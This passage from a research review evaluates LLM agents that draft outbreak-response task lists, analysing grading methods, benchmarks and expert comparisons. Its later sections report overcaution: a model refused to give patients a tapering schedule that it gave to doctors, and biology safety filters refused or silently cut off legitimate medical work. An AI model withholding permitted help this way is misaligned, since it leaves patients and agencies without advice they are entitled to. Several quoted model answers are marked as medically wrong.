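Suppose two experts check the same task list against 20 required actions. Each finds 16 present, so both give it 80%, but they mark entirely different actions as missing. They therefore agree on only 12 actions, or 60%. Two graders who each marked 80% of actions as present at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or −0.25, which means the experts agree less often than they would by chance.

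If the experts' totals matched in this way on every list, their correlation would be 1, even though they never agreed about which actions were missing. An agency needs to know which actions are missing, so the correlation of 0.92 is not much help to it.

### Unclear points in the published account

The study's design is unclear. Mao and colleagues describe randomly assigned groups but also call the study a pre-post design, in which researchers measure the same people before and after a change. Their table of results by seniority lists all 25 participants as users of the system. The average score of the three seniority groups, weighted by size, confirms this because it exactly matches the overall score of 82.4%.

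Everyone probably wrote plans by hand first and then used the agent. If so, people given the same scenarios both times would already know them when they used the agent, which could have made them faster. If they received new scenarios instead, the second set might have been easier.

The paper also gives two figures for the time saved. The results section reports 93.9%, which matches the fall from 24.5 minutes to 1.5. The conclusion reports 61.8%, which would leave more than nine minutes per plan and doesn't match any of the published times. Even the 93.9% may be too high, because the 1.5 minutes may cover only the second draft. If so, a user who needs both drafts spends 3.3 minutes, a saving of 87%.

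Neither total allows much time for checking. The student's first list had 13 tasks, so spending the full 1.5 minutes reading a list of that length would allow about seven seconds per task. The saving can be much smaller when the measured time includes a person's work. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, timed infectious disease specialists in Japan as they completed forms about mpox research. Those who reviewed a model's summary took 27.5 minutes on average, compared with 34.5 for those who worked from the paper alone, but the trial was too small to rule out no saving. Drafting a task list is a different job, but it also isn't finished until a person is satisfied with the result.

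An agency could use some of the time saved to review the agent's draft. A reviewer could spend 20 minutes on it and still finish sooner than someone writing the plan by hand.

The improvement after feedback is even harder to interpret because Mao and colleagues simulated the feedback. Real reports from field teams arrive late, contradict each other and leave things out. Simulated feedback can also reveal the answer, since a sentence about high mosquito counts makes more mosquito control the obvious response.

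The scoring is also unclear. In the student's case, the first list had 13 tasks and the second had five. Experts grading the second list alone against the same checklist would almost certainly have given it a lower score, yet average scores rose from 78.0% to 82.4%. The graders may have counted both lists together or used a new checklist for the second stage. If they counted both together, adding tasks could not lower completeness, so the increase would be weak evidence that the agent had corrected its mistakes.

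Mao and colleagues report that 91.5% of participants rated the system "very helpful" or "extremely helpful". This can't be a simple share of 25 people, since 23 of them would be 92% and 22 would be 88%. It may be an average over several questions. According to Mao and colleagues, users commented that they valued the system as a reliable, instant reference for required actions and time limits. Completeness measures whether the drafts included the required actions, but not whether the time limits were right, and users who trust those limits may not look them up.

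### A trial that would answer the open questions

A trial of the system with its planned expert-review interface would need to measure the draft list and the reviewed list separately, because an agency acts on the reviewed one.

The test should compare three ways of working: writing the list by hand with the usual guidelines, writing it by hand with a printed copy of the stored actions, and reviewing the agent's draft. The second would show how much of the agent's benefit comes from having a good checklist. Each participant could use all three methods on different cases, in random order, so that practice or an easy case wouldn't favour one method.

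Ishikane and colleagues' trial is a useful model, though it had only five reviewers and 20 completed forms. Software randomly assigned the method just before each task and recorded how long the reviewer took to submit the form. The researchers also generated every summary in advance, so all reviewers of a given paper saw the same text. If reviewers of task lists were likewise given identical drafts, any difference between two reviewers' final lists would have to come from the reviewers.

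The cases should include some that don't fit the stored files, such as a disease missing from the knowledge base or a report with no laboratory result. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no such questions. It therefore can't show whether a model expresses uncertainty when the guidance has no answer.

Before the trial, local officials would have to agree on the correct list for each case, including deadlines and responsible offices, and mark the actions whose omission could cause serious harm. Researchers would then put every finished list into the same format so graders could not tell who or what had written it. Two graders would independently check each list for all five kinds of error.

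| Error | What the graders would check |
|---|---|
| Omitted step | Whether each required action, with all its details, is in the list |
| Invented step | Whether the guidelines or the case report support each entry |
| Conflict with a standard | Whether the work described follows the rule now in force |
| Wrong deadline | Whether the time limit and its starting point are correct |
| Wrong responsible party | Whether the named office has the duty at this risk level |

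Clinical researchers already grade this way. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records*, three senior emergency physicians scored records without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. The researchers defined inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications in advance and counted each separately.

The trial should report kappa for each kind of error, because some are harder to grade than others. In a study by Feldman and colleagues, two experts graded the same 100 answers, and kappa was 0.76 for completeness but only 0.46 for factual consistency, or whether the answer conveyed the guidance accurately. Deadlines and responsible offices should be easier to grade, since each has a definite right answer. Graders will often have to use judgment to decide whether a work requirement conflicts with a standard, and a third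 expert may have to settle disagreements.

Recording what reviewers change is just as important. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors found six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts, then checked whether the errors remained in the physicians' notes. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. Of 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand, 21 also lacked the items that the model had omitted. This suggests that many of those omissions were minor, or at least ones that people make too.

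Counting edits would not be enough, because a reviewer may leave a draft alone when it is good or when its errors are hard to see. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents made over 20% fewer edits to a model's summaries than to physicians' summaries. Senior doctors judged the edited model summaries more complete but found slightly more made-up content in them. Graders in a task-list trial would therefore have to check the final list as carefully as the draft.

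Such a trial would also need many more than 16 scenarios, because the worst errors may be rare. If graders found no dangerous error in 16 lists, each from an independent case, the true rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 1%, they would need about 300 lists in a row without a dangerous error.

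## Expert-graded tests of infection-control and public-health advice

Infection control nurses answer questions like those in an outbreak response, but on a smaller scale: which patient to isolate, whom to test, who does the work and how soon. Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, tested how well three language models handled such questions at Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. One prompt asked for a table of actions with a responsible party and a deadline for each, so the answers looked much like outbreak task lists. Sixteen experts graded the answers, compared with three in the Shanghai test, and the study reports how much they disagreed.

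### The Hong Kong hospital study

The cases were 30 real consultations from the nurses' records, with patients' identities removed. They covered outbreaks, exposure to infection, drug-resistant organisms and disinfection. The models were March or April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental).

Each model first wrote questions about the case, which a senior nurse and two microbiologists answered. The model then gave its recommendations twice, once in reply to a plain question and once under the structured prompt with the action table. The Hong Kong models therefore had help from three experts before they gave advice. The published version of EpiPlanAgent has no such question stage, and it would be worth adding one.

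Eight nurses and eight doctors, half of each group senior and half junior, scored every answer from 1 to 10 on five criteria: coherence, conciseness, usefulness and relevance, evidence quality (agreement with guidelines and sound science), and actionability (whether a nurse could carry out the steps in a real hospital). The highest possible total was 50.

| Model (spring 2025 version) | Average total, plain question | Change in total with structured prompt | Change in evidence quality alone |
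|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.77 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.25 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | 33.19 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The two top scorers averaged a little over 7 out of 10 on each criterion, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The structured prompt raised scores only slightly, almost entirely on evidence quality. That prompt also told the models to refer to guidelines such as WHO's, so the raters may have been rewarding the references as much as better advice.

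The structured prompt added columns for the responsible party and the deadline, but actionability scores changed by 0.05 points or less in either direction, so the columns evidently didn't make the advice look easier to carry out. Wong and colleagues set no reference answers, because good practice varies with local disease patterns and hospital policy, and no one checked whether the parties and deadlines were correct. Their study therefore can't show how often a model got either one wrong.

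Gemini returned no answer for 15 of the 30 cases under the structured prompt, even after three attempts at each. Wong and colleagues suspect that its long answers exceeded a limit on the platform they used, but they had no error logs to confirm this. Staff would notice an empty reply, and an office that keeps a manual method could use that instead. If length was the cause, the limit could also cut a list short, which would be more dangerous because staff could mistake the list for a complete one.

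### Errors behind the scores

After the scoring, Wong and colleagues reviewed the recommendations for mistakes. They published six examples, each with a harm rating and the action their experts would have taken.

| Case | Model | Problem with the advice | What the experts wanted | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient carrying drug-resistant *Acinetobacter* bacteria | GPT-4.1 | No single room required | Single-room isolation | High |
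| Positive smear for the group of bacteria that includes tuberculosis | DeepSeek V3 | Start tuberculosis treatment | A genetic test to confirm tuberculosis | High |
| Screening for *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus | DeepSeek V3 | Test stool and urine | Swab the armpits and groin | High |
| Installing a router in the hospital | GPT-4.1 | No structured risk assessment, no clear responsibilities | Assess the risk and control dust accordingly | Moderate |
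| Ending precautions for *Candida auris* | Gemini | Dozens of nonessential questions and no direct answer | Yes or no under hospital policy, with a short reason | Moderate |
| Health worker whose relative has tuberculosis | Gemini | A long document that hid the important steps | A short list with the most critical actions first | Low |

The *Acinetobacter* advice contradicts standard policy, and following it would expose other vulnerable patients. A reviewer would find the mistake quickly by comparing the entry with the hospital's rules, but might miss it when relying on general medical knowledge, because the advice is plausible and would save a busy ward work.

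*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025, also describes errors about isolation. In one of the studies, GPT-4o chose the right antibiotic for all seven patients with sepsis but misjudged the isolation precautions for five. Seven patients are too few for a reliable error rate (the 95% range runs from about 29% to 96%), but the result shows that a model can choose the right treatment for an infection and still be wrong about how to stop it spreading, which is the part that a public health agency is responsible for.

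The tuberculosis error is a step that the evidence didn't yet support. Related bacteria can also turn a smear positive, so the patient might have taken months of drugs for a disease they didn't have. The equivalent in an outbreak would be a draft that included the full response to a confirmed case based on a preliminary test.

Testing the wrong body sites for *Candida auris* might give a negative result, and staff would then end precautions while the patient could still infect others. A system that drafts its next task list from field results would treat that negative result as fact. A reviewer of the second list would see a reasonable decision based on a laboratory report, because the original error was made in the previous round.

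In the router case, building dust can carry fungal spores that cause severe infections in people with weak immune systems. GPT-4.1 could have used the question stage to check whether such patients were nearby, but didn't. The stage therefore protects only against the gaps that a model's questions cover.

Gemini's reply to the health worker has a fault that the five kinds of task-list error don't cover. A list can fail if urgent tasks appear too far down, even when every entry is correct, complete and assigned to the right office. Sorting the entries by time limit would partly solve this, as long as the limits are right.

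Wong and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate themes and did not count how many answers contained a serious error. In the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, 28 of the 31 studies reported a safety problem, 19 reported incomplete answers, and 10 reported fabricated or contradictory content. These figures show how many studies reported each problem, not how often it occurred in answers. In one test the review describes, on 84 blood-culture cases, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the specialists'. None of the 31 studies is later than 2025.

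### How good averages hide unsafe advice

Only one of the five criteria in the Hong Kong test, evidence quality, was about whether the advice was right. An answer that scored 2 for evidence quality but 8 each for coherence, conciseness, usefulness and actionability would total 34, which is above Gemini's average.

Averaging over cases hides errors further. Suppose 29 of GPT-4.1's answers scored exactly its average of 36.77 and the last scored 20. The average would fall by 0.56, about as much as the structured prompt raised it. A manager comparing two versions of a system by their averages could easily choose one that gives a dangerous answer because its layout is better.

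The experts may also have let a good general impression influence every score. Their marks on the five criteria were so closely correlated that a single factor explained 79.6% of the variation. Wong and colleagues take this as support for adding the five marks into one total. But if raters decide that an answer is good before they mark each criterion, a fluent answer with one bad sentence will score well even on evidence quality.

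Newer models can also have similar overall scores but very different harm rates. *WHBench* (April 2026), a test on women's health, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an overall score of 67.1% and a harm rate of 27.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 66.8% with a harm rate of 47.5%. Women's health is far from outbreak control, but any scoring scheme that adds up merits can produce such a result.

An agency that tests task lists could avoid this by failing any list with an entry that experts rate as a high potential harm, whatever the list's total score. It would then report the average quality and the share of lists that failed.

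### How far the experts disagreed

Doctors gave the answers an average total score of 38.83 and nurses 32.06, a difference of 6.8 points that is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst models. Senior doctors gave the highest average, 42.42, compared with 35.23 from junior doctors, while senior and junior nurses both averaged about 32. There were only four senior doctors, so one or two lenient markers could account for much of their higher average.

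Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors mainly checked whether the advice was generally consistent with clinical guidelines, while nurses considered whether it would work on a ward. Both are reasonable checks, but the study had no reference answers, so it can't show which group graded more accurately.

The raters also disagreed about which answers were better, which is a more serious problem than differences in strictness. Wong and colleagues measured this disagreement with a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores strictness. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. A value of 1 would mean that all raters saw the same differences between answers, and a value near 0 that they agreed on almost none of them.

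Their figures describe the average of 16 raters, which is much steadier than any one person's opinion. A standard formula converts the reliability of that average, R, into the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of one rater = R ÷ (16 − 15 × R)

| Criterion | Average of 16 raters (reported) | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.815 | 0.22 |
| Evidence quality | 0.735 | 0.15 |
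| Actionability | 0.533 | 0.07 |
| Usefulness and relevance | 0.478 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 0.411 | 0.04 |

Wong and colleagues call the agreement on usefulness poor even for the average of 16 people's ratings. Knowing that one expert found an answer useful is almost no help in predicting whether another will.

The low agreement between raters doesn't prove that a single signatory would miss the *Acinetobacter* error. Most of the answers were of similar quality, which lowers measured agreement, and marking usefulness out of 10 is vaguer than checking whether a list requires a single room. But it does mean that one expert's general approval is weak evidence of a draft's quality. A signature is stronger evidence when the reviewer has to answer specific questions, such as whether each deadline matches the local rule.

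The gap between professions is a reason to have two people with different jobs sign off on each list. For a dengue list, an epidemiologist could check the entries against the protocol, and a mosquito-control supervisor could check that the crew can do the work in the time allowed. Two senior doctors would probably add less, because they may well look for the same things.

### The four-step review

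Wong and colleagues conclude that the models are not reliable enough to work alone. They propose that an infection control nurse review every draft before use, in four steps:

1. Check the facts in all clinical and procedural claims.
2. Compare the advice with the relevant local and international guidelines.
3. Fit it to the particular patient and hospital.
4. Assess whether it could cause harm or prove impractical.

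The nurse would escalate unsafe drafts through a set route. Comparing the draft with guidelines should catch the single-room advice and the wrong *Candida auris* swabs described above, and fitting the advice to the hospital should prompt the nurse to ask who is near the building dust.

The procedure is weaker at catching omissions, because a reviewer can complete all four steps by checking only what the draft contains. An agency could fix this by having the reviewer begin the second step by going through each action the guideline requires, before turning to the draft. The agency would also need to decide which guideline to follow when local and international ones conflict, because the proposal doesn't specify this. They often differ, for example on how long to wait before declaring a dengue outbreak over.

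Wong and colleagues have not tested the four steps, so it is unknown how long the steps take or how well they catch errors. The panel needed two to three minutes per case to answer a model's questions and get its advice. Looking up every claim in a 13-entry task list would surely take longer.

### Tests of what models know about official guidance

A reviewer's workload depends partly on how often the model gets the rules right. In the largest public-health test, Harris, Grayson and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency built about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 687 government guidance documents (*Healthy LLMs?*, May 2025). The best model, GPT-4.5, answered 92.5% correctly without access to the documents. People without specialist training, who could search the web briefly, answered 88% correctly.

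When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a written reply, GPT-4.5's score fell to 59%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on this version, with 74%. It did better on guidance for the general public (86%) than on guidance for professionals (70%), which is the kind that task lists come from. The main problems were that replies omitted or contradicted guidance, and o1's contradictions often concerned timing.

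One published example could have come from a task list. When asked how long a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after a scabies outbreak, o1 answered four weeks after everyone had finished treatment. The guidance requires 12 weeks after the last known patient's symptoms began. A home that followed o1's answer could end the surveillance while mites were still incubating.

Field epidemiologists in China have tested models on questions closer to outbreak work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Potential in Field Epidemiology Investigation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave six models the 2025 entrance exam for Zhejiang province's training programme on 12 May 2025 and compared them with 35 junior epidemiologists. On 20 multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% and the median junior epidemiologist scored 60%. Two versions of ChatGPT scored 40%, which is not clearly better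 than guessing on so few questions.

The exam's four case questions unfolded in stages, like a real investigation. Most models did well at data analysis. On the question about control protocols for specific diseases, only DeepSeek-V3 scored above the juniors' 75th percentile. The other five models scored between 2.5 and 6.6 out of 10. On outbreak control measures, four models scored above the juniors' 75th percentile, but answers often included irrelevant or unnecessary material. Several models also cited guidelines that do not exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that junior staff, who would gain most from a drafting tool, are the least able to recognise a fabricated reference.

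Most of the models in these tests are now old. The UK multiple-choice questions have since become too easy to separate good models. In May 2026, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' average score was higher on these questions than on any other automatically marked test in its collection. The most recent evidence on official rules comes from general practice in Australia. Between July and October 2026, *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about vaccination schedules, subsidies, billing, professional duties and urgent symptoms.

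| Test | Date | Best score from memory | Best score with the right text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, multiple choice | May 2025; with text, July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-4.5) | About 99% |
| UK guidance, written answers | May 2025 | 74% (o1) | No comparable score |
| Zhejiang exam, multiple choice | May 2025 | 75% (DeepSeek-V3) | Not tested |
| Australian clinical rules | July to October 2026 | 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 100% |

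The 99% figure comes from Feldman and colleagues, who repeated the UK test with retrieval. The lowest Australian score from memory was 51.5%, but every model got at least 90% right when Epstein put the governing rule in the prompt. This corrected 86% of the failures. The result is good evidence for drafting from a knowledge base, as EpiPlanAgent does. However, Epstein always supplied the right clause, and a real system may retrieve an outdated or adjacent one.

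Most of the wrong answers given from memory matched real rules that were outdated or from another country. Of the 153 that Epstein could classify from the July run, 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were rules from another country, and 12% matched no known rule. On one vaccine question, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian recommendation. A reviewer who learned the old rule would find such an answer familiar and reassuring.

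Two weaknesses bear directly on task lists. On one question, the rule allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of 28 models answered that no exception applied, even though they had been given the clause. Trigger conditions often contain similar qualifications. On five immunisation questions where the guideline deliberately gives no instruction, 82% of answers gave one. The 14 days of observation in the second list for the student with dengue may be another example, unless a local rule supplied the number.

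### What exams cannot test

None of these tests covers local rules. The UK and Australian questions come mainly from national guidance, and the Hong Kong study had no reference answers. Its structured prompt gave each model the role of an infection control officer in Hong Kong, but listed American and WHO guidelines as examples of what to cite and included none of the hospital's own policies. A model could score full marks on every test and still give a Shanghai team the national 72-hour deadline instead of the city's 24-hour one.

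The tests also keep the rules fixed while the models answer. Harris, lead author on the UK study, writes on a personal blog that public health guidance is difficult for models partly because it changes so often, and that 31% of the source documents had been at least partly updated in 2024. During an outbreak, a rule may change within days, after a crew has started work under the old one. Zhang and colleagues released new facts at each stage of their cases but did not change the protocols.

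Examiners can also rely on outdated guidance. Epstein took the answer to a question on rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. The first scoring marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. Graders of outbreak lists could make the same mistake with a checklist only a week old. A useful test would give the agent the same case before and after a rule change, leaving the old document in the knowledge base. The second draft should differ only in the entries the change affects, and both versions of the checklist should be dated.

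Finally, these tests do not measure what happens when people act on the advice. The harm ratings from Hong Kong are expert predictions about advice that nobody followed. Of the 31 studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed, 21 used invented or curated cases, and most asked each question only once, so they could not show whether a model's answer would change if asked again. In June 2026, Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues still found mainly written cases, retrospective comparisons and small pilots, with few studies that tracked patient outcomes (*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*). Measuring the harm from the four-week scabies answer would require following care homes for at least the full 12 weeks, because new cases could appear long after the checks had stopped.

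## Tests that count what a plan leaves out

The checklist in the Shanghai test let graders count missing actions, but the completeness score did not account for harmful steps that a plan added. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) scores both. It tests mission analysis, the stage of US military planning in which staff work out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Military planning differs greatly from dengue response, but both require staff to read many official documents and write down what the situation requires, who must act and what limits apply.

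### Scoring omissions and wrong moves separately

The test has ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, as in a real crisis. Twenty models read the documents and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words.

Planning experts had already written 1,257 pass-or-fail items. Of these, 1,100 are things a sound brief should contain, and the other 157 are specific mistakes, such as presenting a moderate-confidence assessment as confirmed fact. A language model then judged each brief against the items without seeing the original documents.

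Each requirement has a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on its importance, and each wrong move costs 5 or 9 points:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) ÷ (total weight of all requirements)

A perfect brief scores 1 and a blank one scores 0. A brief with more harm than merit scores below zero.

Suppose the scoring list for a dengue case has three requirements: a search for other patients (9 points), mosquito control at the patient's workplace (5 points) and a routine report (2 points). It also lists one wrong action, and a plan that quarantines the patient's classmates loses 9 points.

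| Hypothetical draft | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search and mosquito control, no report | 67% | (14 − 0) ÷ 16 = 0.88 |
| All three requirements, plus the quarantine | 100% | (16 − 9) ÷ 16 = 0.44 |
| Only the quarantine | 0% | (0 − 9) ÷ 16 = −0.56 |

The draft with the quarantine scores higher on completeness, but lower on the weighted score, than the draft that lacks a routine report. The weights are a matter of judgment, but the ranking of models in MA-Bench was almost the same when every item counted equally. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the number of serious wrong moves separately, because one such move can matter more than its effect on the score suggests.

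The method only penalizes mistakes that the experts predicted. If they had not thought of the quarantine, the second draft would score a perfect 1. The judge also couldn't detect an invented fact, because it wasn't given the documents. A test of outbreak lists would therefore need a separate check for invented steps.

### What the models missed

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, including credit for avoiding wrong moves. Counting only the requirements, it met 59%, and the weakest model met 32%.

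Pass rates depended heavily on where the answer was. The rates below combine the 16 models in the main comparison, and the dengue examples show what a similar requirement might look like in an outbreak.

| Where the answer was | Requirements met | Similar requirement for dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% | Give the 24-hour limit for the investigation |
| Spread over several facts | 49% | Draw a risk area around every place where the patient spent long periods |
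| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% | Decide which site to treat first when there is only one crew |

Missing 42% of plainly stated facts is a poor result, and a reader could easily overlook such a gap. In a scenario set around Cuba, a table listed seven governments that had offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the document three times in its brief but wrote only "willing regional partners". Anyone checking the citations would have found them correct, but the staff would not have known which embassies to call. The same model named all seven governments in another brief on the same scenario, so an agency could run its drafting software several times on the same case and look for actions that appear in only some of the lists. This wouldn't reveal an action missing from all of them.

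Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also sorted the failed requirements by type, using keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported. The keyword method could not classify another 28%.

The breakdown behind the 2% covers only requirements that a brief failed to meet. It leaves out false statements about anything else, so models may write false things more often than the 2% suggests. When the judge looked for the listed wrong moves, it found 27% of them. Models averaged between 3.1 and 5.0 wrong moves per brief, and about half were of the most serious kind. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but came fifth overall, so an agency choosing a model would need to look at both wrong moves and overall performance.

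Mistakes were especially common in the part of the brief that sets out known facts, where models made 44% of the listed mistakes. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as established. The Hong Kong advice to start tuberculosis treatment after a preliminary test was the same kind of mistake.

The count of wrong moves is less certain than the count of omissions. Four military planners graded a sample of the same items, and most of them agreed on 42 of the items about wrong moves. Among those 42, the judge found the mistake in about 19 and the planners found it in about seven. Confusing wording may explain some of the difference, since a "pass" on these items meant the mistake was present. But if the planners were right, the models made fewer wrong moves than the averages suggest.

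### Length limits

The 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, with an average gain of about 0.1. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.51 to 0.70 and moved from third place to first.

Part of this gain came from restoring text that the word limit had cut off. The prompt warned models that graders would see only the first 3,000 words, but 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs were longer and lost their endings. GPT-6 Astra always stayed within the limit. Without the limit, its briefs were three times as long and its score rose by 0.08. A health agency would have to decide whether a few more required actions are worth making a reviewer read three times as much. For a task list, it would probably be better to allow as many entries as the case requires and keep each one short.

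A length limit can also produce something that looks like a refusal. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a test of withheld medical advice, found that GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the questions written as if from doctors, but always answered those written as if from patients. Of the model's 86 blank answers, 85 had reached the limit on output length. Drafting software should record why each reply ended, because staff can raise a length limit but can do little about a refusal except use another model.

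### Requirements that the model has to infer

Longer briefs didn't close most of the gap, and having the models reason longer before answering helped even less. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low and high reasoning effort, and no model's score changed by more than 0.08. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

The models met 72% of the requirements to repeat limits they had been given. They did much worse on requirements that involved planning ahead, meeting 41% of those about whether the available forces and resources were sufficient, 38% of those about future decisions, and 31% of those about what the commander still needed to find out.

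In one brief, Claude Opus 5 listed the opposing government's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another. The experts wanted it to explain how protecting civilians would exploit those weaknesses. The model included all the facts but never explained that connection.

EpiPlanAgent's second list for the student with dengue has no mosquito-control task, which may be a similar gap. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking what each new fact changes.

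### Withheld answers

A model may also leave out an answer it can produce. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios in which the right advice conflicts with the caution a model is likely to show, then scored harm from omissions and harm from bad advice separately.

In one scenario, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and will have no psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, all five answers included a schedule.

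Gringras compared eight such pairs of questions across five models. Answers to doctors covered 82% of the actions likely to trigger a model's caution, and answers to patients covered 69%. For other actions, the figures were 73% and 71%. The gap appeared almost entirely where caution was likely, so general differences in answer quality don't explain it well. But the two versions of each question also differed in wording and clinical detail, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own.

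Scores depend heavily on the grader when the question is as broad as "how harmful was the omission?" Claude Opus 4.6 rated 551 answers as causing some harm by omission, but Gemini 3 Flash rated 477 of those as causing none. Gringras attributes the disagreement to the scoring instructions, which limited the penalty for a refusal that referred the user to sources of help. In MA-Bench, where each item concerns one specific requirement or mistake, two judges from different companies agreed on 84% of items.

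These scenarios were designed to provoke caution, so they can't show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use. Omissions are also common in less contrived medical cases. Gringras cites NOHARM, a study of 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice, in which omissions made up more than three-quarters of all errors.

In MA-Bench, a separate content filter cut off all five of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four of five on another, in mid-sentence and without any message. Without these nine briefs, the model's score rises from 0.43 to 0.51, about level with Claude Opus 5. Staff would probably notice a sentence that stops halfway, but not a task list that ends between two entries. To catch such cases, the software could require a fixed closing line, such as the total number of tasks, and reject any list without it.

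### Whether biology safeguards block outbreak work

AI companies filter some biology questions because the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. An outbreak agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a filter could plausibly block its requests too.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while three other models refused almost none. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 99.4%. The diagnosis prompt stated that the model was assisting a specialist physician, but this did not get the requests past the filter. When the researchers removed that statement and repeated the refused questions, the model still refused 91% of them.

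These figures are already out of date. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and changed the filter in August. This cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology requests are still diverted.

An agency can't assume that the weaker model will always take over when the first model refuses. Okonkwo and colleagues sent their questions through the interface that other software uses to reach the model, and they found no sign that another model had taken over in any of the 1,945 refusals. Most of the refusals they examined closely contained no text. An agency that connects its drafting software through this kind of interface should have a second model ready and should label each draft with the name of the model that wrote it.

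Other companies' models vary widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. But *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine argues that safeguards may be hardest on scientists who study diseases common in poorer countries.

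None of this evidence is about outbreak response, and there appears to be no published test of whether safeguards block outbreak response work. Most tasks in a dengue list, such as tracing a patient's movements or emptying water containers, are very different from what the filters are meant to stop. The student's second list came closer, since it included comparing the virus with other strains and testing mosquitoes for it. An agency could check for blocking with little effort by running a practice case for every disease in its knowledge base, and again whenever the model or its filter changes.

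### How human experts compare

MA-Bench has no scores for briefs written by people. A planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had the planners only grade briefs. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 62% is worse than a competent staff would do.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with people, though on business problems. Experts wrote 413 practical questions from their own experience, such as whether a German supermarket chain should expand into Italy, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. For 33 of the questions, there was also a human-written ideal answer, which other experts graded alongside the models' answers without knowing which was which. An answer "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

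| Result on the same 33 questions | Human expert | Best model (Claude Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| General quality, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.04 |

The model was close to the experts on general quality, which covered reasoning, clarity and practicality, but it missed nearly half of the checklist.

The comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until an older and smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist. Arnal and colleagues therefore show that a good answer was possible, but not that a typical professional would beat the model. In Shanghai, where the professionals worked to someone else's checklist, their handwritten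 plans contained 68.7% of the required actions.

### Does the same problem apply to outbreaks?

An outbreak agent will probably omit fewer actions than the models in MA-Bench, because its knowledge base already lists the actions that a disease might require. The model doesn't have to infer, for example, that a dengue case calls for a door-to-door search.

MA-Bench gives a rough idea of how much this could help. The 16 main models failed 54% of all requirements but 42% of those stated in one document. If every requirement had been as easy as those, the models would have failed about a fifth fewer, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the failures in place.

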